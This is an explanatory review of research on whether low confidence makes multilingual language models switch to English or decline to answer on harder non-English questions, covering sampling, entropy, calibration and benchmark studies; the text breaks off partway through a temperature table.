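# Language switching and abstention in non-English language models when confidence is low

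## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of these models learned from far more English than any other language. Some people who use them in other languages report that, on hard questions, the model switches to English or declines to answer. A common explanation is that low confidence causes both.

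Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Bengali for the capital of France and gets a reply in Bengali. Then they ask, again in Bengali, how many ways eight guests can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together. This time the model replies in English or writes that it cannot answer. Users have made similar complaints, such as a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled "Model ignores user language". A few thread titles show that people run into the problem, but not how often or on which questions.

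The explanation bundles together four statements:

1. Language switching, meaning output in a language the user neither used nor asked for, becomes more frequent as questions get harder.
2. Low confidence causes that increase.
3. Abstention, meaning declining to answer because the answer is not known or not certain enough, increases with difficulty in the same way.
4. One confidence signal drives both behaviours.

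Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Counting English replies to easy and hard Bengali questions can show that switching rises with difficulty, but not why. Hard questions also tend to be longer and more technical, and either property might cause the model to reply in English. To show that confidence is the cause, a researcher has to change the model's confidence while holding the question fixed, or compare equally hard questions on which its confidence differs. Showing that one signal drives both switching and abstention is harder still. Both could rise simply because the model saw little Bengali in training. Even if one signal does drive both, something else must determine whether the model answers a given hard question in English or abstains.

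### How a model picks the next word

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(vᵢ) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token vᵢ and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. Under greedy decoding, which operators usually select by setting T to 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

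Otherwise it draws a token at random, often after cutting off the unlikely ones. Nucleus sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set V′ whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales what remains:

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summing over every token u in V′

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) give a toy example in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. The text so far is "the quick brown", and the model has five candidates for the next token, including 狐狸, the Chinese word for fox.

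| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Chance of selection, T = 1, p = 0.75 | Chance of selection, T = 0.5, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 0.365 | 0.418 | 0.660 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| cube | −0.10 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.121 |
| 狐狸 | −0.20 | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0 |
| after | −0.30 | 0.128 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 1, the probabilities of the three leading tokens add up to 0.731, just short of p = 0.75, so the Chinese word enters the nucleus and has a 16% chance of being sampled. At T = 0.5, the same three tokens pass the threshold and the Chinese word drops out. Lowering p to 0.7 at T = 1 also removes it.

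A model can switch languages even when it always picks the most probable token. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the open model Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke switching, at positions where a wrong-language token was among the candidates. That token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, so greedy decoding would have picked it. The confusion point is the position where the first token of an unintended language appears.

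Shannon entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, in bits:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A peaked distribution over five tokens, with 0.96 on one and 0.01 on each of the others, has an entropy of 0.96 × 0.059 + 4 × 0.01 × 6.644, or about 0.32 bits. A flat distribution, with 0.2 on each token, has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The five candidates in the toy case have an entropy of 2.20 bits at temperature T = 1, which is nearly flat. At T = 0.1, the same logits give 0.04 bits. The operator can therefore change entropy a lot by adjusting the temperature, without changing anything the model has learned, so entropy readings are comparable only at the same temperature.

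### Three kinds of confidence

"Low confidence" can refer to at least three measurements. Token-level confidence is how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are on a single token, so low entropy means high confidence. Answer-level confidence is how likely the answer is to be right, estimated from the model's own signals, such as agreement among repeated samples. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its certainty, for example "80%".

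In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) measured three confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and English. The first was the token probability of the chosen option letter. The second was agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. For the third, Grimbly used a separate prompt to have the model write its confidence as a percentage.

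These measurements can disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If each appears a third of the time, entropy over the wordings is 1.58 bits. Farquhar and colleagues instead compute semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning first. Here it is zero because all three answers mean the same thing, so the model is uncertain only about the wording.

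In a bilingual version of this example, which is more relevant to switching, the next token partway through a Bengali sentence is equally likely to begin "প্যারিস" or "Paris". Token entropy is 1 bit, and random sampling produces the English word half the time, but the city is the same in every sample. If most switches are like this, they are caused by low confidence in the token, and the popular explanation that the model lacks the answer is wrong.

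The opposite mismatch occurs in reasoning models, which write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace often already contains the conclusion by the time it ends, so the answer's tokens look almost certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. After one round of reasoning and answering, the probability of the answer in later rounds rose to nearly 1. On one benchmark, the more often a trace mentioned the predicted answer, the higher that answer's final probability tended to be, even when it was wrong. The probabilities of the final tokens don't show whether a new trace might have reached a different answer.

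Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports a case from a model with half a billion parameters. Token entropy for the answer "D" was 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.922 bits. The two figures are hard to reconcile if both describe the same draw, because the model should then return D nearly every time. The tests were also small, at 20 to 50 questions each, so the case is a better example of the mismatch than a measure of its size.

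Stated confidence also differs from token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations just after an answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities did. The two kinds of confidence are hard to compare because the token score depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, and the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

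A model's statements about its abilities can also be false. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered no when asked whether it could write or speak Welsh, then translated a Welsh sentence correctly. A model could decline a question in Welsh because of the same error about its abilities.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. It is often worse outside English, but even good calibration would not be enough to make abstention work. Grimbly describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. The model is nearly perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to decline because it is the same for all of them.

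### Difficulty and confidence

Difficulty is how often those who try a question get it wrong, while confidence describes one model's output. In *GanitLLM*, Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar (2026) graded Bengali maths problems by having Qwen3-32B try each one 32 times. They counted problems with 25 to 32 correct attempts as easy and labelled those with 1 to 8 "Olympiad". This works well for sorting training data, but it would be a poor way to test the claim on Qwen3-32B itself, because a model that solves a problem in 30 of 32 attempts also gives the same answer in at least 30 of them. Difficulty and answer-level confidence would then be nearly the same number, which would guarantee a link between them. Grimbly avoids this problem by scoring difficulty from the errors of up to 5,226 other models.

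That score is also limited because it describes the English version of each question, and translation doesn't reliably preserve a question's difficulty. Across the questions in Grimbly's two main benchmarks, accuracy in English and accuracy in the African languages correlated at only 0.35 in one and 0.15 in the other.

Models can also be confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but entropy separated the two only a little better than chance. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models lost an average of 3.5 points of accuracy across 13 languages other than English, but their confidence generally fell by less. So more switching on harder questions does not by itself show that confidence was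 low when the model switched.

### What counts as language switching

A model can use the wrong language for a whole reply, a few lines or a single word. Marchisio and colleagues call all three "language confusion" and built the Language Confusion Benchmark to count such errors. Other researchers use the term "language drift".

Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, define code-switching, by contrast, as alternating between two or more languages within a single utterance or discourse, which bilingual people do routinely. It also follows patterns. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, compared real code-switched sentences in 11 language pairs with a slightly altered copy of each, and bilingual readers consistently preferred the originals. It is not a mistake for a Bengali speaker to use an English technical term,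 or for a model to repeat it.

When users mix languages, they may not say which language the reply should be in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that only 45 of 335 real Korean–English conversations specified it. People usually infer the reply language from the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar of the sentence, so an English question with two Korean nouns calls for an English answer. If the instruction and the attached text are in different languages, a summary should follow the instruction and an edit should follow the text. Oh and colleagues do not penalise names or technical terms that the model carries over from the prompt. Unwanted switching can also be away from English. When English questions contained Chinese phrases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 replied in English only 8.8% of the time.

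Reasoning traces need to be scored separately from final answers. Roy Dipta and colleagues observed that Qwen3 tended to reason in English and then answer in Bengali, even when instructed to do both in Bengali. A user who sees only the answer would not notice the switch. Thinking-language consistency is the share of traces in the requested language, and answer-language consistency is the same share for final answers. Neither measure can sensibly require text to be entirely in the requested language. In training, Roy Dipta and colleagues rewarded traces that were at least 80% Bengali, which left room for mathematical notation.

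### What counts as abstention

Much of the research uses "abstention" more broadly than the claim does. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any refusal to answer, whether the reason is the question, the model's knowledge or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is unclear because more than one film has that title. A model cannot know who wrote *Starlight Reverie* because the novel is invented. A model might judge a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock to be harmful.

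Only the example about the novel tests the claim. Declining the lock-picking request is a safety refusal, which a model can make even when it knows how to pick a lock. Asking which *Casino Royale* the user means is a sensible response to an unclear question.

The three reasons for declining are less separate inside the model. For each reason, Itai and colleagues computed a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activations. Pushing the activations along one direction also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons. Safety training might therefore change how often a model abstains without changing what it knows.

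*AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for abstention, counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses high uncertainty, for example with "I don't know", or points out a problem with the question. A direct answer without caveats does not count. Wen and colleagues treat "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, and they exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question.

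Scoring software can confuse language switching, abstention and factual error. Some replies are unreadable to the program that extracts answers, and in Grimbly's African-language tests, counting those as wrong reversed which of two prompts looked more accurate. Exact-match scoring, which compares a reply with a reference answer character by character, also fails a correct answer in the wrong script. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, argue for counting script changes and factual errors separately. Otherwise, depending on the scorer, an English reply to a Bengali question could be recorded as a switch, a wrong answer or no answer. If switched replies are recorded as no answer, abstention could appear to rise with switching when only switching did.

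Even a clear "I don't know" may not come from low confidence. When Marwah and colleagues put an irrelevant English paragraph before factual questions, five models abstained 81% to nearly 100% of the time. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that an extra answer option could make models decline questions they were able to solve, and that this effect was stronger on harder problems. Abstention that rises with difficulty could therefore come from low confidence or from a badly worded prompt.

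### Which models the claim covers

"Non-English model" here covers both multilingual models used in a language other than English and models built for one such language. Bengali has several single-language models, including TituLLM and TigerLLM. The two groups overlap because developers often start from a multilingual model. For example, Roy Dipta and colleagues made their Bengali maths model from Qwen3-4B, and their training raised the Bengali share of its reasoning from 14% to over 88%.

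Bengali is also a low-resource language, meaning little text is available for training, even though it is the seventh most spoken language in the world. Roy Dipta and colleagues cite one large model whose training text was 0.026% Bengali, compared with 0.4% Chinese. A model with a Bengali name may still have learned mostly from English text.

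## Evidence that switching increases with harder questions

Several studies have found more language switching on harder tasks, mostly in reasoning models. How much that matters depends partly on how often models switch on ordinary requests.

### How often models switch on ordinary requests

In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues used their Language Confusion Benchmark to test 12 models in 15 languages. The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts, where the reply should be in the same language as the prompt, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, which ask in English for a reply in another language, such as an essay in Korean.

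The main score is the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the expected language:

LPR = (R − E) / R

Here R is the number of responses and E is the number with at least one line in the wrong language. The fastText program identifies the language of each line longer than four words. A single English line in a ten-line Arabic response fails the whole response. A separate word-level score checks the responses that pass for stray words in the wrong language. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it detects only characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a French sentence.

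OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time on monolingual prompts and 92.4% on cross-lingual ones. Meta's Llama 3 70B passed 46.0% of the time on monolingual prompts and never in Korean, while its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 99.0%. A model's base rate of switching can therefore change greatly from one version to the next. The benchmark stops each response at 100 tokens, so it misses any later switch.

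In a 2025 test, *Language Confusion Gate* also found low rates when commercial models translated English text into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The test included only texts whose reference translation has no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output is probably an error. The table gives the share of translations with at least one stray character.

| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin letters |
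|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These rates are for translation, where the request specifies the output language and includes the text to translate. They don't show what happens when someone asks a hard question in Thai, because the test did not vary difficulty.

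Comparable rates for the frontier models of late 2026 are hard to find. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, but it examined which languages they support. Over 20 prompts, GPT-5.4 listed 187 languages, and language-identification software confirmed 134 of them. A model that supports many languages could still switch on hard questions.

More recently, *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on smaller open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families. Models from the same family had the most similar patterns of confusion. The paper also measured how well examples in one language helped a model do a task in another. This measure correlated moderately with confusion for some tasks, but not consistently across tasks or models. We would expect a more consistent correlation if switching were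 simply a sign that a model is struggling with a language.

### Complex prompts

The Language Confusion Benchmark offers some evidence on difficulty, all from its cross-lingual prompts. These are synthetic instructions from Okapi, real ChatGPT requests from ShareGPT, and deliberately complex prompts written by human annotators. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the time on Okapi, 97.6% on ShareGPT and 82.1% on the complex set, so it failed about seven times as often on complex prompts as on Okapi. All 12 models did worst on the complex set, and Cohere's Command R fell from 89.7% on ShareGPT to 39.0%.

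Marchisio and colleagues concluded that prompt complexity was a more likely cause of language switching than prompt length. The complex prompts were much longer, with a median of 159 words, compared with 15 and 18 in the other two sets. But when the researchers sorted prompts into short, medium and long thirds, they found no clear pattern in the pass rates.

But a complex prompt is not necessarily a hard question. One example contains a text and instructions to list the statistical techniques in it, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise it in 100 words. The last instruction is "Reply in Turkish." A model could be confident in every answer and still fail to follow that instruction. The text is also in English, so the model has many English phrases to copy.

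The placement of the language request also affects the pass rate, although it doesn't make the task harder. Command R passed 69% of the time when the request was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean", and about 85% when it stood alone at the start or end.

The benchmark's monolingual prompts are all fairly simple, and pass rates differed little among those sets. So the complex-prompt result doesn't show what happens when someone asks a hard question in Hindi and expects a reply in Hindi.

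### Maths problems at four levels of difficulty

Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested that situation more directly in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*. They used *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 maths problems in 18 languages. Human experts sorted the problems into four levels of 125 each, from school word problems to Olympiad and research-level questions.

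Shafique and Marchisio tested eight open models, five of them reasoning models, in eight of the languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. They prompted the models, in the language of each problem, to think and answer in that language. They ran each model on the problems with three random seeds at a sampling temperature of 0.6. They then used software to identify the language of each trace and final answer, and calculated thinking-language consistency and answer-language consistency for every model, language and level.

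As difficulty rose, the scores followed one of four patterns:

- **The output stayed in the requested language.** Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept to English almost 100% of the time on English problems, while its accuracy fell from 94.0% at the low level to 14.0% at the top.
- **The output was in another language throughout.** Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote none of its traces for Arabic problems in Arabic, even at the low level.
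- **Consistency declined gradually.** For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Russian, thinking-language consistency went from 97.1% at the low level to 86.7% at the top.
- **Consistency collapsed.** For the same DeepSeek model in Telugu, it went from 99.2% at the low level to 11.7% at the medium level.

Shafique and Marchisio call the last pattern a language consistency breakdown. They define it as a drop of at least 30 percentage points in either score between one level and the next:

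TC(d) − TC(d + 1) ≥ 30, or AC(d) − AC(d + 1) ≥ 30

In Bengali, the DeepSeek model's thinking-language consistency fell from 97.9% on low-difficulty school problems to 1.6% on medium-difficulty university exercises. Its answer-language consistency fell from 98.1% to 0.5%, so it answered almost none of the university exercises in Bengali.

The models differed greatly, as the table shows. The last three are non-reasoning models, which write no separate trace. All counts are out of eight languages.

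| Model | Average accuracy | Languages with a breakdown in traces | Languages with a breakdown in answers | Languages with answer consistency below 90% at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.3% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.5% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 42.7% | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32.5% | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 62.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
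| Gemma-3-12B | 31.3% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6% | – | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 50.4% | – | 0 | 0 |

The result doesn't depend on the choice of 30 points. With a threshold of 70, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still has answer breakdowns in five languages, and the four models with no breakdowns still have none.

A model can have a zero in the table without keeping to the requested language. OLMo-3-7B-Think had no breakdown in its traces partly because few of them were in the requested language to begin with. Averaged over all levels, only 0.5% of its traces for Arabic problems were in Arabic. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking often reasoned in English or Chinese when the problem was in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu, but it gave at least 90% of its final answers in the right language even at the top level.

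Results from the two Phi models suggest that difficulty alone does not cause switching. Phi-4-mini-instruct solved 15.6% of the problems and Phi-4-mini-reasoning solved 32.5%, so the problems were harder for the instruct model. Yet only the reasoning model had breakdowns, which occurred in four languages. Writing long traces, or the training that teaches a model to write them, probably matters as well.

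Removing the instruction to think in the user's language, such as Bengali or Telugu, didn't help. Shafique and Marchisio tested whether that instruction was causing the problem by letting two of the reasoning models think in any language and asking only for the answer in the user's language. At the top level, answer-language consistency was still below 90% in six languages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and in seven for Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

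All eight models are small by current standards, and all the questions are mathematical. The breakdowns may look different, or be absent, in frontier models and in other subjects.

### What else changes between the levels

The four PolyMath levels differ in more than difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took the problems for each level from different sources, and they report the average problem length and how much of the text is natural language rather than formulas.

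| Level | Source of the problems | Average length in tokens | Share of natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | MGSM, a set of school word problems | 72 | 97.4% |
| Medium | University exercises, entrance exams, easier contests | 101 | 43.5% |
| High | Selective contests, such as the American AIME | 126 | 55.7% |
| Top | Olympiads and research-level questions | 134 | 54.7% |

The paper says the share of natural language rises with difficulty, but its figures show that share falling steeply from low to medium difficulty and then partly recovering.

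The collapses in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili all occurred between the low and medium difficulty levels. Between the same levels, the share of OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers to Chinese problems that were in Chinese fell from 77.6% to 13.9%. At that step, formulas go from under 3% of the text to more than half. A low-level Bengali problem is a short story about ducks and eggs, almost all of it in Bengali words. A medium-level problem may have only a few Bengali words around an equation written in the same notation as in an English textbook. The model might switch because the problem contains less Bengali, even if the equation is easy for it to solve.

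The source of the problems also changes between the low and medium levels. MGSM is a widely used public benchmark, so models may have been trained on its problems, or close copies, in several languages. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues plotted the English versions of all the problems by similarity of content, the low-level problems stood apart, while the other three levels partly overlapped. The step from low to medium therefore changes the kind of text as well as the difficulty.

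Comparing only the upper three levels would be fairer, because they are more alike. This comparison reveals little in Bengali, where the DeepSeek model's consistency was already near zero at the medium level. In Russian, consistency was high enough to fall further, with the model's thinking-language consistency at 88.9% over the whole benchmark. If that average weights the four levels equally, the medium and high levels together averaged 85.9%, slightly below the 86.7% at the top level. On that assumption, the Olympiad problems produced no more switching than the two levels below them did on average, although they were much harder.

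On the Bengali problems, this model was slightly more accurate at the medium level than at the low level (50.9% against 47.5%), perhaps because it had changed language. It is therefore unclear whether the medium problems were harder for it.

Competition maths doesn't always make models abandon the requested language. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) used AIME problems, the kind in PolyMath's high level, and measured how often models reasoned in the language they were told to use. Most complied at high rates in most languages. One model, English-s1k, complied between 70% and 100% of the time across ten languages.

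### Puzzles of increasing size

Making a single type of puzzle larger avoids some of these problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads what each islander says and works out which are knights and which are knaves. The puzzles come from one generator and have two to eight islanders, which gives seven levels of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini translated them from English into Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

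They measured mixing by identifying the language of each line in a trace and computing the entropy of the shares of text in each language. The formula is the same as for token entropy, but the result doesn't measure confidence. If half the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French, the entropy is 1.49 bits. If all the lines are in one language, it is zero, even when that language is the wrong one.

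Language mixing mostly increased with the number of islanders in the puzzle, across models and languages. It was most common when the puzzle was in neither English nor Chinese. The final answers stayed closer to the language of the puzzle, which means much of the increase was in text that many users never read.

Entropy is an ambiguous measure of switching because it doesn't show which language dominates. For a Hindi puzzle, a trace that is 90% Hindi and 10% English scores 0.47 bits, and so does one that is 10% Hindi and 90% English. A model that reasoned entirely in English on the hardest puzzles would score zero, the same as if it had never switched. Rising entropy could therefore mean that a model is using less Hindi or more.

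In at least one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, switching clearly increased with difficulty. As the number of islanders in Hindi puzzles increased, the share of Latin script in the model's traces rose and the share of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, fell. This is better evidence that difficulty matters than the PolyMath results, because the text of the puzzles changes little between levels.

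The same study found a similar trend in multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the average entropy was 0.11 in elementary maths, 0.32 in high-school maths and 0.39 in college maths. Chemistry, physics and computer science usually showed smaller increases from high school to college, but there were exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's entropy was 0.21 in both high-school and college chemistry.

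Models also mixed languages more in science and maths than in history, philosophy or management, although neither group was clearly harder, judging by the models' accuracy. Technical content therefore seems to encourage mixing by itself. This makes the maths result harder to interpret, because college maths is both more difficult and more technical than elementary maths.

Trace length is a further problem, and larger puzzles don't remove it. Harder problems usually need longer traces, which give the model more chances to switch. Suppose that at each line of a Hindi trace there is a 1% chance that the model switches to English for good. A 20-line trace would then finish in Hindi 82% of the time, and a 200-line trace only 13% of the time. Switching would rise steeply with difficulty even though the risk per line stayed the same. Comparing the rate of switching per line, or the share of traces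 that have switched by, say, line 20, would help account for trace length.

Wang, Lange and colleagues also excluded traces that never reached a final answer. They report that, for most models, such traces occurred only in specific cases. But if models fail to finish more often on large puzzles, the data for the hardest level lack some of the traces where the models had the most trouble.

A newer set of problems could keep the wording even more constant. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) built templates for 94 tasks in 14 languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, which a program fills in at adjustable difficulty. One template asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so larger numbers make the task harder without changing any of the Bengali words. Moving from the easiest settings to a hard one lowered average accuracy by up to 31 percentage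 points, so the range of difficulty is wide enough to test for switching. Native speakers checked the templates in ten languages, but not in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili, where awkward wording could affect the results.

### Harder problems during training

Difficulty can also affect which language a model uses during training. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied models as they were trained with GRPO, which has a model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that earn the most reward. The models drifted towards the language that dominated their earlier training. The drift was minimal in Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean and severe in Thai and Ukrainian.

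One model for a language with a moderate amount of training text kept reasoning in that language while it trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. After the researchers added harder problems, its reasoning switched to English.

This gives a different reason to expect switching on hard questions. If English traces earned more reward on hard problems in training, the model may have learned to use English for them. It could then switch as soon as it recognises a competition problem, even when it is confident about the next word and the answer. Someone who studied only the finished model would see switching rise with difficulty and might wrongly attribute it to low confidence.

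### Switching that changes while the questions stay the same

If difficulty were the main cause, switching should stay fairly steady when the questions do. In several experiments it changed a great deal.

*LinguaMap* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B questions from three benchmarks, first in one language and then in a mixture of languages. With the mixture, the model's average language consistency, or how often it used the expected language, fell from 45.17% to 8.35%. Its accuracy largely held up, which suggests that the questions had not become much harder for it. Part of the drop in consistency may reflect the ambiguity of a mixed prompt.

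Compressing a model can have a similar effect. Shafique and Marchisio tested models on the same problems and prompts before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit method called GPTQ reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking-language consistency in Russian from 88.9% to 61.4%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 37.6% to 37.0%. In Chinese, the same method raised OLMo-3-7B-Think's consistency from 11.3% to 44.2% and lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points.

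Further training can also change the rate. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an average mixing entropy of 0.07 on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. After additional training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the same model, now called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, averaged 0.23. Wang, Lange and colleagues found an increase in all three pairs of models they compared.

None of this rules out an effect of difficulty. A hard question could make a model switch to English when its prompt, training or compression has already brought it close to switching. But an operator who sees more English replies this month than last can't conclude that users are asking harder questions, because a software update or a change in the system prompt could also cause the increase.

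### From difficulty to low confidence

The popular explanation also depends on harder questions lowering the model's confidence, but none of these comparisons between easy and hard questions tests that. The researchers did not report token-level, answer-level or stated confidence for the responses whose language they recorded.

Difficulty can't replace those measurements. Phi-4-mini-instruct got most of the PolyMath problems wrong and rarely switched languages, but this is evidence against low confidence as a cause of switching only if the model's confidence was low, which it may not have been. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may have had high confidence in its method on the medium-level Bengali problems when it switched out of Bengali.

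Shafique and Marchisio's existing data could take the question a little further, because they ran each problem three times, which gives a rough measure of agreement. Within one level and one language, they could check whether the model switches more on problems where its three answers differ than on problems where they match. Comparing problems from the same level would remove much of the difference in source and notation. They would still need to check trace length, because an unsure model may also write more before it answers.

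Marchisio and colleagues measured token entropy at the positions where one model switched languages, but they used a small separate sample and did not use it to compare easy prompts with hard ones.

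## How an uncertain next-token choice can change the language

Low confidence in the next token can turn a Bengali reply into an English one through five events:

1. Several tokens are plausible, so none has most of the probability.
2. At least one of them belongs to another language.
3. That token is probable enough to enter the nucleus, the set the software samples from.
4. The software draws it.
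5. The model reads the drawn token as part of the text so far and continues in the new language.

An uncertain choice doesn't always change the language of the response. If five Bengali words are equally plausible, entropy is high but there is no English word to sample. The model may also return to the right language after one stray word. In an example from Marchisio and colleagues, Command R put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence and carried on in Korean. In another, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, was answering in Chinese about the uses of oil when it switched to German mid-sentence and continued in German.

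The earlier toy example, in which 狐狸 is one of five candidates to follow "the quick brown", shows how temperature affects the third event. The nucleus threshold is again p = 0.75.

| Temperature | Entropy in bits | Tokens in the nucleus | Chance of drawing 狐狸 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.20 | 4 | 0.162 |
| 2.0 | 2.29 | 4 | 0.205 |

At T = 0.3, "fox" has a probability of 0.775, which passes the threshold by itself, so the software can only pick "fox" even though entropy is still above 1 bit. The risk depends on both how flat the distribution is and where the Chinese word falls relative to the threshold.

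### Entropy where switches begin

Marchisio and colleagues looked for this pattern in real output. They generated 100 tokens with Command R for each of 15 Chinese prompts, at T = 0.7 and p = 0.75. English appeared in five responses, at nine confusion points. They compared the entropy and the number of tokens in the nucleus at those points with the values at the rest of the 1,500 positions.

| Positions | Average nucleus size | Average entropy |
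|---|---|---|
| 9 confusion points | 3.56 | 1.228 |
| 491 other positions in the same five responses | 1.61 | 0.337 |
| 1,000 positions in the ten responses without English | 1.61 | 0.365 |

Entropy averaged 0.356 over the 1,491 positions without a switch, less than a third of the figure at the confusion points. At one of the nine confusion points, the software sampled the English word "called", which was only the third most likely token but had a 22% chance of selection.

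The uncertainty was local to particular points in the response. Average entropy over whole responses was 0.353 for those containing English and 0.365 for those without it. If the model had switched because some prompts made it uncertain throughout the response, we would expect average entropy to be higher in the responses containing English.

The comparison uses only nine confusion points from one model, and some come from the same response. Part of the difference in entropy also follows from how sampling works. The software can draw a second- or third-ranked token only when the nucleus contains at least two tokens, so switches of that kind can't happen at the many positions where the model is nearly certain. A better comparison would be with equally uncertain positions where the model stayed in Chinese. If 5% of the other positions were as uncertain as the confusion points, there would be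 about 75 such positions without a switch, compared with nine with one. High entropy would then be a poor predictor of switching, even if most switches required it.

### What happens when the temperature changes

Varying the temperature is a more direct test, because it changes token-level confidence while the model and the question stay the same. Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R at five temperatures, with p fixed at 0.75. The word-level pass rate in the table tracks stray English words in six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The two right-hand columns give the line-level pass rate.

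| Temperature | Word-level, average | Word-level, Japanese | Word-level, Chinese | Line-level, monolingual | Line-level, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 98.8% | 68.1% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 94.9% | 92.3% | 98.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 90.3% | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 96.8% | 64.0% |

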